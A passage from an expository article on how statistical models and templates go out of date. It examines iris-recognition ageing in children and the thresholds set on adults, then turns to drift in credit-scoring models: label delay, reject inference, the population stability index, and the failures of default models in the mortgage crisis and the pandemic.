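According to the paper's summary, iris rejection rates stayed below 0.5% throughout, but OpenIris rejected 8 of 330 genuine left-eye pairs (2.42%) after 48 months. The researchers attribute this to chance in a sample that the pandemic had reduced. If the comparisons were independent, chance would be a poor explanation, because the average rate would produce about one rejection in a sample of this size, and eight or more would occur in about one in 50,000 such samples. Chance becomes plausible if one or two children with bad scans supplied most of the eight. Rejections did cluster by child, since all 164 pairs that at least one matcher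 rejected came from 26 children.

Most of those rejections involved poor images, with blur, hair or a half-closed eye. Children rejected by a matcher in one session were often accepted in a later one, which would be hard to explain if their irises had permanently changed. Time may still have contributed. The pairs that both matchers rejected were on average 57 months apart, compared with 45 months for those that only OpenIris rejected, although the paper cites these figures as evidence that elapsed time did not cause the rejections. The rejection rate also rose between the early and late intervals, from 0.10% to 0.20% for VeriEye and from 0.07% to 0.33% for OpenIris.

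### Separating ageing from enrolment cohort

Scores can appear to fall with time even if no child's scores change. Suppose children enrolled at four have blurrier first scans than those enrolled at ten, and also account for most of the long gaps between scans. Average scores would then be lower at long gaps because more of the children compared there had blurry first scans.

Mixed-effects models, like the one that Bahmani and Schuckers fitted to face scores, deal with this by giving each child a separate baseline and slope. In simplified form, the score of child i in comparison j is

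yᵢⱼ = β₀ + βT·Tᵢⱼ + (other factors) + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢ·Tᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where T is the number of months since enrolment, u₀ᵢ and u₁ᵢ are the child's own departures from the average baseline and slope, and ε is the remaining noise. The other factors include age at enrolment, image quality and the difference in pupil size between the two scans. A child with a poor first scan now has a low baseline instead of pulling down the trend, so βT mainly reflects how scores change within the same child.

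The table compares the results for the two matchers. Its last row converts the monthly changes into standard deviations, using the paper's effect sizes for age groups.

| | VeriEye | OpenIris |
|---|---|---|
| Better matches have | higher scores | lower distances |
| Default threshold, set on adults | 36 | 0.35 |
| Threshold set on these children | 34 | 0.42 |
| Monthly change, left and right eye | −0.60 and −0.68 | +0.00024 and +0.00029 |
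| Worsening over eight years, in standard deviations | 0.46 and 0.52 | 0.48 and 0.58 |

On this scale the two matchers worsened at nearly the same rate. Yet Venkataswamy and colleagues attribute OpenIris's decline to "genuine" ageing and VeriEye's to "developmental confounding" between children enrolled at different ages. They suggest that OpenIris is more sensitive to small changes in texture, and VeriEye to the quality of the first scan.

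Their case for VeriEye rests on two further models. The first replaces months since enrolment with the change in the child's age in years, and in it scores fall by 7.29 points a year for left eyes and 8.17 for right eyes. These are the earlier monthly slopes multiplied by twelve. The second includes age at enrolment, age at the later scan and elapsed time together, and in it the monthly change for right eyes shrinks from −0.68 to −0.16 and is no longer statistically significant. But age at the later scan equals age at enrolment plus elapsed time, so this is the problem of age, period and birth year again, and no data can divide the trend among the three. The model could be estimated only because the researchers had recorded ages in whole years, which made the sum slightly inexact. They acknowledge that the model violates identifiability, but still draw their main conclusion from it.

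A lasting disadvantage from early enrolment cannot explain the slope either, because the first model already allowed for age at enrolment and for each child's baseline. In a separate test, VeriEye's scores did fall faster for children enrolled young. Right-eye scores fell by 0.67 points a month more for a child enrolled at four than for one enrolled at ten. This difference may well be related to development, but for the operator, a template that matches less well because the child has developed is still going out of date.

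The paper also reports a direct test in which the two matchers' trends differed. However, VeriEye's scores fall as matches get worse, while OpenIris's distances rise, and the description of the test does not mention reversing either measure. If neither was reversed, equal declines in match quality would look like opposite trends, with a difference of roughly the size reported.

The group's two earlier studies, both based on VeriEye alone, had also reached different conclusions. *Iris Recognition Performance in Children* (2021) followed 209 children for three years and found a small ageing effect that was statistically significant but of no practical importance. Das, Venkataswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Performance of Iris Recognition in Children*, followed 230 children for six and a half years and concluded that ageing had no impact on performance. Taken together, the three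 studies are most consistent with a slow decline in match scores, most of which start far enough from the threshold that the decline causes few rejections.

### A threshold set on adults

Both matchers came with thresholds their developers had set for adults. The threshold that suited the children was almost the same for VeriEye but much looser for OpenIris, where raising it from 0.35 to 0.42 cut false non-matches from 2.65% to 0.29%.

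At its default setting, OpenIris rejects about one genuine comparison in 38. Changing the threshold removes nearly nine in ten of those failures with the same eyes and the same templates, although an operator might reasonably have blamed the children's growth. The two thresholds differ by 0.07, while a child's Hamming distance rises by only about 0.003 a year at the rates in the table, so applying the adult threshold to these children had the same effect as more than 20 years of ageing. New templates would not have solved this, because the threshold would have been just as strict for them.

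In face recognition, by contrast, a threshold set for adults was too loose for young children and produced too many false matches between them. A threshold set on one population can be too strict or too loose for another, and only testing on the new population will show which.

Venkataswamy and colleagues say that the new OpenIris threshold keeps false matches at about 0.1%, but the main text does not give the false match rate at a threshold of 0.35, so some of the improvement may have come from accepting more strangers. The study also tested no adults. Adults scanned with the same camera in the same classrooms might have needed a looser threshold too, in which case the mismatch was partly due to equipment and setting.

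### The proposal for 10 to 12 years

Venkataswamy and colleagues call the Aadhaar schedule and the five-year cycle of NEXUS, a North American trusted-traveller programme, "unnecessarily restrictive". They propose that a good iris scan taken at seven or older could remain valid for 10 to 12 years.

No child in the study went that long between scans. The longest gap was eight and a half years, and only 63 children reached it. Even if none of them had been rejected, the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the sample size) could not exclude a problem affecting up to 4.8% of children. The paper applies this rule to comparisons rather than to children, which gives much tighter limits but treats repeated scans of one eye as independent evidence.

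The thresholds are a further difficulty because the researchers chose them using the same comparisons they used to report the error rates. They argue that this is harmless because a threshold does not affect how well a matcher separates genuine pairs from false ones. That is true, but the threshold does affect the false non-match rate, on which the proposal relies. They also set each threshold using data that included the latest scans, so it already allowed for eight years of drift that an operator enrolling children in 2016 could not have seen. The bias is probably small because they chose only one number per matcher. Setting the threshold on half of the children and testing it on the other half would have removed most of the doubt.

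Based on a rough extrapolation, the proposal may still be workable. If OpenIris's rejection rate kept multiplying at the pace it did between the early and late intervals, it would reach about 0.65% after 12 years, which is above the 0.5% that the paper treats as acceptable but far below the rates for faces. This estimate also assumes good scans from one type of camera, whereas Aadhaar enrols children across India.

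The choice of seven as the minimum age has less support. Children enrolled at six or seven scored about the same as those enrolled at four or five. Those enrolled at eight or nine scored clearly better in some comparisons, and those enrolled at ten to twelve did so in all of them.

The proposal would change Aadhaar less than critics imply, because a child scanned at five already keeps the same iris template for ten years, or twelve if the family uses the whole grace period. Venkataswamy and colleagues recommend that children enrolled between the ages of four and six be scanned again at ten to twelve, which is earlier than India requires.

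Passports also have fixed expiry dates, but they run from the date of issue. The United States issues them for ten years to people aged 16 or over and for five years to younger children. The shorter period suits a document that relies on the face, since MagFace's rejections of growing children rose steeply after about four years. Aadhaar sets a single date for replacing both the photograph and the iris scan taken at age five, which will be too late for the face or too early for the iris.

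An operator could also renew templates based on image quality. Among the pairs that both matchers rejected, 96% included an image with a quality score below 45 out of 100. Rescanning children whose first image scored below 45 would address many likely failures years before a rescan at a set age would, provided that not too many usable templates also scored that low.

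## Slow change among loan applicants

Credit scoring uses statistical models to predict which borrowers will fail to repay. A lender has to wait months or years to learn whether a prediction was right, and meanwhile new applicants replace the people whose records were used to build the model. By comparison, rescanning a child's iris shows within seconds whether the old template still works. There is also a long-running argument in credit scoring over whether simple models stay valid longer than complicated ones.

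### A UK bank's loans, 1993 to 1997

In the 2006 paper that described lenders' frequent updates, Hand analysed data on 92,258 customers who took out 24-month unsecured personal loans from a major UK bank between January 1993 and November 1997. The data contained 17 predictors for each customer, and 8.86% of customers turned out "bad", which in consumer credit often means falling three months behind with repayments.

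Hand fitted a classification rule to data from just before the period he plotted, kept its coefficients fixed, and found that its error rate rose over time. Since the rule had not changed, the customers must have changed. But the error rate alone doesn't show how they changed, because it depends partly on how many customers default. A rule that approved everybody would misclassify 8.86% of this group, and more if defaults became more common.

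Hand then compared two types of rule. Linear discriminant analysis adds up the predictors with fixed weights and compares the total with a cut-off. A decision tree splits customers on one predictor at a time, so the effect of one predictor can depend on another. He fitted both to every second customer among the first 5,000 and tested them on the even-numbered customers up to the 60,000th. Bad customers were rare, so he weighted the errors to make the two classes count equally. At a bad rate of 8.86%, this makes accepting a bad customer count about ten times as much as refusing a good one.

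The tree did better at first, but its lead had clearly begun to shrink by around the 40,000th customer. The bank made about 1,560 of these loans a month on average, so that customer arrived a little over two years after the first.

### Waiting for outcomes

The bank could not have used the tree for most of its two-year working life because of label delay, the time between making a prediction and being able to check it. A borrower can default at any time, but full repayment normally comes only at the end of the 24 months, so after one year nearly all the loans with a settled outcome would be defaults.

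To get an unbiased sample of 5,000 finished loans, the bank would have to wait until two years after it lent to the 5,000th customer. Hand estimates that it would have reached about the 40,000th customer by then, and the average rate of 1,560 loans a month gives a similar figure of about 42,500. The tree would therefore have come into use just as its advantage over the linear rule was disappearing.

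In *Comment*, a reply to Hand, credit-scoring practitioner Gayler (2006) describes similar delays across the industry. Lenders usually allow at least a year for defaults to appear, collect applications for long enough to cover seasonal variation, and then need time to build and install the model. The model's oldest data are commonly three years old when it is deployed. Models are also commonly used for three years, by which time those data are six years old. Hand reported that lenders updated their rules every few months, so practice evidently varied a great deal.

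To avoid waiting for final outcomes, a lender could count every loan that has not yet defaulted as good. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, tested this shortcut on 4.2 million mortgages. Classifiers trained on these provisional labels greatly underestimated default rates for the six most recent years of lending, with a median error of 59% to 66%. Recent loans looked safe because they had had less time to default. Leaving out unfinished loans causes the opposite error, because the recent loans that remain include too many early defaults.

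Provisional labels also cause errors in automatic rules for deciding how much history to train on. These rules compare recent data with older data and discard the older data if the two differ. Even if nothing has changed, the youngest cohort looks different because its outcomes are unfinished, so the rules can discard older data by mistake. This mistake becomes more likely as the amount of data grows, and Yin and colleagues prove that, with enough data, several standard rules end up keeping only the youngest cohort.

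Their correction divides the defaults seen so far by the cohort's maturity, which is the share of its eventual defaults that have already happened. Lenders can estimate maturity from older loans. Suppose that older loans had shown 40% of their seven-year defaults by the age of two, and that 2% of the current two-year-old loans have defaulted. The estimated seven-year default rate is then 0.02/0.40, or 5%. To pool several cohorts, the lender uses

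p̂ = Σ Sⱼ / Σ nⱼmⱼ

where cohort j has nⱼ loans, Sⱼ defaults so far and maturity mⱼ. A young loan thus counts as a fraction of a finished one.

Correcting for maturity reduced the error in the classifiers' predicted default rates by more than half for mortgages after 2012, but by only 18% to 42% in the crisis years of 2006 to 2012. It also reduced the error by 73% in a dataset of small-business loans and by 91% in one of civil court cases.

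The correction assumes that new loans default on the same timetable as old ones. In one example from the paper, defaults in a young cohort arrive 30% faster than before, and the lender has seen two years out of seven. The correction then overstates the final default rate by 19%, so a real fall of less than 16% would look like a rise. In principle, the lender could estimate the cohort's own timetable from its early defaults. But in this example, it would need 58 times as much data to match the precision possible with a known timetable, and such estimates brought no significant gain in any of the four datasets the team tested.

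### Applicants the lender refused

A lender cannot learn by waiting whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, because they never received a loan. Working out what they would have done is called reject inference. It matters because a new model has to score everyone who applies, not only people like those the lender accepted.

Suppose that 1,000 people with low incomes apply for loans. Two hundred of them have savings, which a loan officer asks about but the application form does not record. The savers would default at a rate of 5% and the others at 25%. If the officer accepts only the savers, the bank's records will show a 5% default rate for people with low incomes. A model trained on those records and used in place of the officer would predict 50 defaults among the 1,000 applicants, but 210 would default. The model is invalid for these applicants even though they have not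 changed over time.

Hand notes that selection would do no harm if it depended only on the recorded predictors, and if the model included everything relevant and had the correct form. He doubts that anyone could safely claim this. Even then, the lender would need some accepted customers of every type. Stine's *Comment* (2006) repeats Hand's example of a lender that finds drivers of white cars are poor risks and stops lending to them. When it rebuilds the model a few years later, none of its customers drives a white car, so the risk factor is missing from the data and the lender has to discover it again. Retraining, the usual remedy for an outdated model, has removed a risk factor that may still be valid.

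The problem also affects Hand's experiment. His data cover only people who received loans, so the rising errors could partly reflect changes in whom the bank accepted. A lender could avoid this uncertainty by accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but this would lead to some extra defaults.

### Do simple models age better?

Hand thinks the tree lost its lead for a general reason. Most of a model's accuracy comes from a few large patterns, and each refinement adds less than the one before. He illustrates this with predictors that each have correlation τ with the outcome and ρ with one another. His formula for the variation left unexplained simplifies, so that the share explained by d predictors is

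R²(d) = dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If each predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other predictor, one predictor explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, two explain 33% and three explain 37.5%. Real data also showed diminishing returns. On ten datasets, linear discriminant analysis, a simple method, achieved at least 85% of the improvement that the best published method made over always guessing the most common class.

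A broad pattern, such as defaulters having lower incomes on average, is more likely to last than a fine one, such as a particular combination of age, job and postcode. Complex models get their extra accuracy from fine patterns, so they can lose more accuracy when the population changes. Gayler reports that practitioners similarly expect the effect of a single predictor to last longer than an interaction between several. He suggests fitting a linear rule first, then fitting a tree to whatever the rule leaves unexplained, which limits the damage if the tree's patterns stop holding.

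Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers neglect population drift but saw no reason why older methods should resist it better. The usual protection is regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Most modern methods have a setting for this, and Friedman argued that developers who expect drift should turn it up further than ordinary cross-validation suggests, since cross-validation tests a model on data from the same period as its training data. Older methods offer less control and may simplify too much or too little for the problem.

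Friedman also disputed how Hand measured progress. On one of the ten datasets, the linear rule achieved 91% of the possible improvement, but its error rate was 8.3%, compared with 1.4% for the best method. A post office that reads addresses by machine would misdirect twice as much mail if its error rate doubled.

In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) accepted the point about regularisation but replied that developers often do not know what drift to expect, so they cannot know how much regularisation to apply. He argued that simple models are better in that situation. He also suggested that he and Friedman had different fields in mind, since populations probably drift more in credit and fraud than in science and engineering.

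Not knowing how applicants will change is a good reason to distrust fine patterns, but it does not show that an old method ignores the right ones. A fairer test would have included a more heavily regularised tree. Stine, who was sympathetic to Hand's view, asked for more real cases in which complex models had failed. Hand's loan experiment used one bank and 2,500 training customers. At the average rate, only about 220 of them would have been classed as bad, so another sample could have produced a rather different tree.

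### Newer models on later loans

Two studies from 2026 allow a similar comparison with newer methods. Both include boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Their simple model is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of predictors into a probability.

*A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether existing borrowers at Nykredit, a Danish lender, would default within 12 months. The researchers built the models on data from 2017 to 2019 and applied them unchanged to 177,338 borrowers from 2021 to 2024. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 2013 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender,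 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The table gives each model's AUC and its lead over logistic regression on the same data.

| Data and model | AUC, original period | AUC, later period | Lead, original period | Lead, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nykredit, logistic regression | 0.8902 | 0.8823 | | |
| Nykredit, boosted trees | 0.8940 | 0.8852 | 0.0038 | 0.0029 |
| LendingClub, logistic regression | 0.6365 | 0.6534 | | |
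| LendingClub, boosted trees | 0.6524 | 0.6592 | 0.0159 | 0.0058 |
| LendingClub, random forest | 0.6121 | 0.6222 | −0.0244 | −0.0312 |

All three complex models lost ground to logistic regression, as Hand would have expected, but boosted trees still ranked borrowers best in the later LendingClub data and kept a small lead at Nykredit. The Nykredit change of 0.0009 is too small to count as evidence, because the paper's tests imply a sampling error of roughly 0.004 for such differences. The LendingClub change is larger, since boosted trees lost almost two-thirds of their lead in three years.

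In his rejoinder, Hand said that adding good predictors usually helps more than changing the type of model. The Danish study supports this. Brunholm and colleagues also built a version of logistic regression that uses each borrower's daily account history instead of month-end figures. Its AUC was 0.8996 in the original period and 0.8901 in the later one, higher than that of logistic regression both times and numerically higher than that of boosted trees. When they gave it only month-end data, most of the gain disappeared.

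Complex models can also keep a large lead over simple ones on later data. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) presents eight industrial datasets in which the test cases come from a later period than the training cases. One contains loan applications from the consumer lender Home Credit, with 696 features. On the later applications, boosted trees scored an AUC of 0.867 and a linear model 0.817. A lender that chose the linear model because it might age better would have started with an AUC 0.05 lower.

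Rubachev and colleagues also compared tests on later cases with tests on randomly chosen ones. In six of the eight datasets, though not in Home Credit, the boosted trees' lead over neural networks was smaller on later cases. A random test split can therefore exaggerate one method's advantage over another. Because neural networks are not simple models, this result is better evidence about particular methods than about simplicity.

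### When performance improves despite drift

The LendingClub models ranked borrowers slightly better in 2016 than in 2013, but retraining could still improve on them. Shoeibi and colleagues trained new models on four-fifths of the 2016 loans and tested the old and new models on the remaining fifth. The new models' AUC was higher by 0.008 to 0.016, though some of that gain may come from their larger training set (234,445 loans compared with 134,804).

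Rubachev and colleagues found a related pattern in the Home Credit data. They trained several neural networks and used the disagreement between them as a rough measure of how far the data had shifted. Over time the measured shift grew while the error rate fell, so the models seemed to improve. They suggest this happened because outcomes can become less noisy and therefore easier to predict. They think a model trained on the later period would have done better still, but this is an inference for Home Credit, whereas the LendingClub study measured the difference directly.

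A lender therefore learns more by comparing the old model with a newly trained one on the same recent cases than by comparing the old model's scores across years. But retraining may not help. When Rubachev and colleagues refitted the last layer of a neural network to the most recent fifth of its training data, its AUC on Home Credit stayed at 0.8545.

In the LendingClub study, the models' predicted probabilities held up less well than their rankings. The recorded default rate rose from 15.6% in 2013 to 23.3% in 2016, and the predictions missed the observed rates by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Adding one constant to each model's log-odds reduced the gap to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. This adjustment helps diagnose the error, but a lender could not have used it in time because the constant came from the 2016 default rate.

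The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, also worsened, by 0.047 to 0.049. This adds little evidence against the models, because predicting the true default rate for everyone each year would have produced almost the same change, from 0.132 to 0.179. The score gets worse as defaults become more common, up to a rate of 50%. At Nykredit, defaults became rarer in the later period, which probably explains why all three models' Brier scores improved while their AUCs fell.

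It is unclear how much of the rise in LendingClub defaults was real. The public dataset leaves out unfinished loans, which tends to make recent years look riskier, as explained above. Shoeibi and colleagues could not check how much this contributed to the rise because the data lack each loan's length and the date its outcome was recorded.

### The population stability index

Lenders do not have to wait for outcomes to see whether their applicants have changed. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard. The lender divides a variable, such as income or the credit score itself, into bins. If e is the share of people in a bin when the lender built the model and a is the share now, then

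PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

with the sum running over all the bins. Suppose that a lender sets four score bins so that each holds 25% of applicants, and that the shares later become 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%.

| Bin | Share then (e) | Share now (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% | 0.0511 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 0.0112 |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 0.0091 |
| 4 | 25% | 35% | 0.0336 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1050 |

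No term can be negative, because a − e and ln(a/e) always have the same sign. Gains and losses in different bins therefore both raise the PSI instead of cancelling. By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and 0.25 or more means a substantial change. The PSI here is 0.105, barely enough to count as a small change.

These limits are the same whatever the number of applicants or bins. If the population has not changed and the original shares are exact, the PSI multiplied by the number of applicants approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With 100 applicants in ten equal bins, chance alone pushes the PSI above 0.1 about 35% of the time. With 10,000 applicants, chance alone would push it above 0.002 less than 5% of the time, so a lender that acts only when the PSI reaches 0.1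 will ignore many real changes.

Replacing the limits with a significance test creates another problem, because the test can flag changes too small for most lenders to care about. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although the PSI is only 0.0001.

The researchers propose alternatives that measure the size of a change and do not depend on the number of applicants. One is the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum of the smaller share in each bin. In the four-bin example it is 15 + 20 + 25 + 25, or 85%, which is easier to explain to a manager than a PSI of 0.105. Another, based on effect sizes, gives 0.17 for the same example, above the 0.1 that the researchers treat as practically significant. The choice of measure can therefore turn a borderline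 result into a clear warning. The PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not in the other, for instance because the lender has started taking applications online.

### False alarms and missed changes

The PSI does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. Suppose the default rates in the four bins are 20%, 10%, 6% and 4%. In the table, applicants shift towards the safer bins, so the expected default rate falls from 10% to 8.2%. If the shares had shifted the other way, to 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%, the expected rate would have risen to 11.8%, but the PSI would still be 0.105.

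The PSI can be badly misleading, as the imaginary lender from the first section shows. For type of employment, the PSI was 0.42 after the harmless covariate shift, well above the upper limit. It was only 0.002 after the label shift that nearly doubled defaults, and exactly zero after the concept drift that reversed the risk ranking.

Changes in measurement can also raise the PSI, even when the population stays the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that checks the credit record of everyone in the market, which adds one enquiry to each person's file. They treat this as a disturbance with no real effect on the model's accuracy. But if the model uses recent enquiries as a sign of risk, it will now overestimate the risk of many people whose circumstances have not changed, so the rise in the PSI would be a valid warning.

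A lender that monitors only the average predicted risk can miss changes among its applicants. If one characteristic moves applicants towards higher predicted risk and another moves them towards lower, the average may hardly change. The lender therefore needs to check the individual characteristics too.

Once a lender knows which borrowers defaulted, it can look for the cause of any fall in the model's performance. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes checking possible causes in a fixed order. The lender first checks whether the fall is larger than chance would produce. It then reweights the old data to match the current mix of products, and after that the current mix of applicants. If the model would have done equally badly on the reweighted old data, the population has become harder to rank and the model may be no worse. Only a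 fall that remains after these steps suggests that the relation between inputs and default has changed. Wang has tested the procedure only on simulated data.

Lenders cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes by measuring the inputs alone, so they have to wait for outcomes. In a sudden downturn, many borrowers can default before the lender has enough finished loans to build a new model.

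## Credit scores in the mortgage crisis and the pandemic

US mortgage lenders faced such a downturn after 2006. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, followed loans that Fannie Mae, a government-backed company, had bought from lenders. The study looked at each loan a year after it began and counted a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind in the following 24 months. The default rate was 1.3% for loans made in 2004, 9.8% for 2007 and 0.4% for 2010, so the odds of default rose about eightfold and then fell by about 96%. During the pandemic, credit scores failed in a different way, rising even as unemployment soared.

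### Predicting one year's defaults from another's

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) measured how such swings affect a fixed model. They used a database covering between 37% and 70% of the US mortgage market and fitted a separate logistic regression to the loans made in each year from 2004 to 2016. The inputs included the borrower's credit score, their debts relative to income, and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Each model then predicted how many loans from every other year would default within two years.

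The table shows some results for loans used to buy a home. The last column gives the error of a cruder forecast, in which the default rate stays the same as in the training year.

| Trained on | Default rate | Tested on | Default rate | Model's error | Error if rate assumed unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 8.58% | 2007 | 11.79% | −37% | −27% |
| 2007 | 11.79% | 2006 | 8.58% | +47% | +37% |
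| 2007 | 11.79% | 2015 | 1.42% | +363% | +730% |
| 2015 | 1.42% | 2007 | 11.79% | −84% | −88% |
| 2012 | 2.10% | 2013 | 1.77% | +5% | +19% |
| 2012 | 2.10% | 2016 | 1.81% | −20% | +16% |

Between 2006 and 2007, the model did worse than the crude forecast. One likely reason is that fixed-rate loans rose from 78% to 90% of the total, and a model trained on 2006 loans probably treated them as safer than adjustable-rate loans. A real lender would have done even worse, because the two-year outcomes of 2006 loans were not complete until the end of 2008.

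Kiefer and Mayock also tested whether better economic forecasts would have helped. They gave the models the actual later changes in house prices, mortgage rates and local unemployment, which no lender could have known. This cut the 2006 model's underprediction of 2007 defaults from 37% to 12% for home purchases, and from 52% to 32% for refinanced mortgages. But even with this information, a model trained on 2005 purchase loans overpredicted defaults in 2015 by 109%.

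The relation between borrowers' characteristics and default had changed too. In the 2007 model, borrowers who put down almost no deposit were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who borrowed less than 60% of the home's value. In the 2016 model for home purchases, the difference was 0.9 points. Some narrowing is inevitable when defaults become rarer, but the difference had shrunk by a factor of 20 while the overall default rate had fallen by a factor of 6.5. A small deposit is riskiest when home prices fall, because the borrower soon owes more than the home is worth and cannot repay the loan by selling it.

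Random forests usually did worse than logistic regression, which seems to support Hand's preference for simple models. But the comparison may be unfair, because some of the random forests' errors may come from the cut-off for predicting default rather than from the trees. The researchers counted a loan as a predicted default if more than 70% of the trees voted for default, and they had chosen that cut-off using loans from 2004.

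### Modelling choices that survived the crisis

Tan tested which ways of building a model would have kept it accurate on later loans. The models were boosted trees trained on loans made up to 2005 and tested on loans made from 2007 to 2009. They used the facts known when each loan was made and summaries of the borrower's payments over the first year.

The basic version had an AUC of 0.857 on the crisis loans, and 0.885 when trained on all years and tested on a random sample from all years. These figures are not strictly comparable, because a model can also score higher on the second test by telling good loan years from bad ones. Still, the model ranked borrowers well through a severe crisis, probably because its inputs showed who had already fallen behind.

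Tan began with three monthly measures of payment, including how late the borrower was, and then added three more, such as how far the remaining balance was behind schedule. The added measures raised the AUC on the crisis loans by 0.016. They also made the results more consistent, reducing the AUC gap between models that differed only in their random settings from 0.014 to 0.001.

Adding economic conditions helped or hurt depending on how the model used them. Tan first added two public series, the national unemployment rate and the yearly change in house prices, as ordinary inputs. This raised the AUC by 0.017 when training and test loans came from the same mix of years but lowered it by 0.002 on the crisis loans. A decision tree splits each variable at values found in its training data. Unemployment in the training data ranged from 4.4% to 5.6%, so the trees could not distinguish 5.6% from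 the 10% reached in the crisis.

In the second approach, the two economic series changed how the model summarised a borrower's payment history. Depending on the economy, an old missed payment could count for longer, or a new one could count more heavily. Across five runs with different random settings, this raised the AUC by 0.015 to 0.021 on the Fannie Mae crisis loans and by 0.006 to 0.013 on loans bought by Freddie Mac, a similar company. When Tan replaced the economic series with the calendar date, the AUC on the Fannie Mae crisis loans fell by 0.021 in one run and 0.046 in another, so the benefit came from the economic information, not just from letting the model change over time.

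These gains depended on averaging five boosted-tree models, which individually ranged from a loss of 0.011 to a gain of 0.018. The gains also came from scoring loans made in bad years as riskier than those made in better years. Tan found no reliable improvement in ranking borrowers within the same year. A lender with a fixed cut-off could still benefit, since it would approve fewer loans in a bad year. But a lender choosing the best thousand of this year's applicants might gain nothing.

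### Information that lenders stopped gathering

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) argue in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* that using default models helped to make them wrong. In their account, lenders sold their mortgages to investors in large bundles, a practice called securitisation. Investors and rating agencies judged these loans by recorded facts such as the credit score and the size of the deposit. They could not verify a loan officer's impression that an applicant's job was insecure or that a valuation was too high. Such "soft" information costs money to gather, and a lender planning to sell the loan received the same price with or without it.

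In the previous section's example, if the loan officer stops asking low-income applicants about savings and lends to all of them, the default rate rises from 5% to 21%. The answers on the application form stay the same, and so does any score based on them. Economists call this kind of problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. A relation estimated from past behaviour can break down once people have a reason to behave differently.

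To test the idea, Rajan and colleagues used data on securitised subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) made between 1997 and 2006. Over that period, the share of subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% to almost 85%. They fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. For 2004 loans it predicted a default rate of about 6.1%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. The table gives the shortfall in percentage points for loans made in 2005 and 2006, and the results of two attempts to reduce it.

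| Loans made in | Model trained on 1997–2000 | Model retrained on all earlier years | Retrained, with actual later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Retraining removed about two-fifths of the error, but a lender could not have removed that much at the time, because the model for 2006 loans used the two-year outcomes of 2005 loans, many of which were still unknown in 2006. Falling house prices explain much of the remaining error. They cannot explain the underprediction for loans made up to 2004, because the national house-price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

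Other evidence fits the idea that lenders stopped gathering soft information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006, so lenders had apparently come to rely much more on these recorded facts when setting rates. The model's errors were also larger for borrowers with low scores and, from 2003, for those who had not fully documented their income and assets. A loan officer would have learned the most from questioning these borrowers. As a check, the researchers used earlier loans to predict defaults on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, and the average error was close to zero.

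Interest rates among people with the same score became more alike. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that cheaper funding led lenders to accept riskier borrowers, because lenders should then have charged the riskier ones more, which would have spread rates out. The journal version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), describes a more active process in which lenders had an incentive to make loans that looked good on the reported characteristics even when unreported ones suggested a worse borrower.

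Kiefer and Mayock find this explanation unsatisfying because their models also failed on loans made after 2008, when this kind of private securitisation had almost disappeared. Their results show that default models can fail without it. However, many of these later failures were overpredictions of default during a recovery, whereas Rajan and colleagues were explaining underpredictions while house prices were rising. A weakness in Rajan and colleagues' study is that its main check on the economy covers only house prices. Unemployment rose from about 4% in 2000 to about 6% in 2003, which could account for some of the early errors. Comparing well and poorly documented loans guards against this only if both groups of borrowers were equally sensitive to a weaker economy.

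Monitoring credit scores alone would not have warned lenders. The average score in the data rose from 611 in 1997 to 636 in 2006, which suggested that borrowers were getting safer. Other recorded inputs pointed to rising risk, as down payments shrank and the share of loans with limited or no documentation rose from about 25% to about 45%. The rating agency Standard & Poor's changed its model only in November 2007, when it raised predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

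### Paused payments and rising scores

In April 2020, US unemployment reached 14.8%, higher than at any point in the 2008 crisis. But in Tan's Fannie Mae data, only 0.68% of loans made in 2020 and 1.00% of those made in 2021 later defaulted. A model trained on 2008 data to associate rising unemployment with defaults would have predicted many defaults that did not occur. Building economic conditions into the payment summaries had worked in the mortgage crisis, but in the pandemic it raised the AUC by only 0.004 to 0.005 for Fannie Mae loans and gave no reliable gain for Freddie Mac loans.

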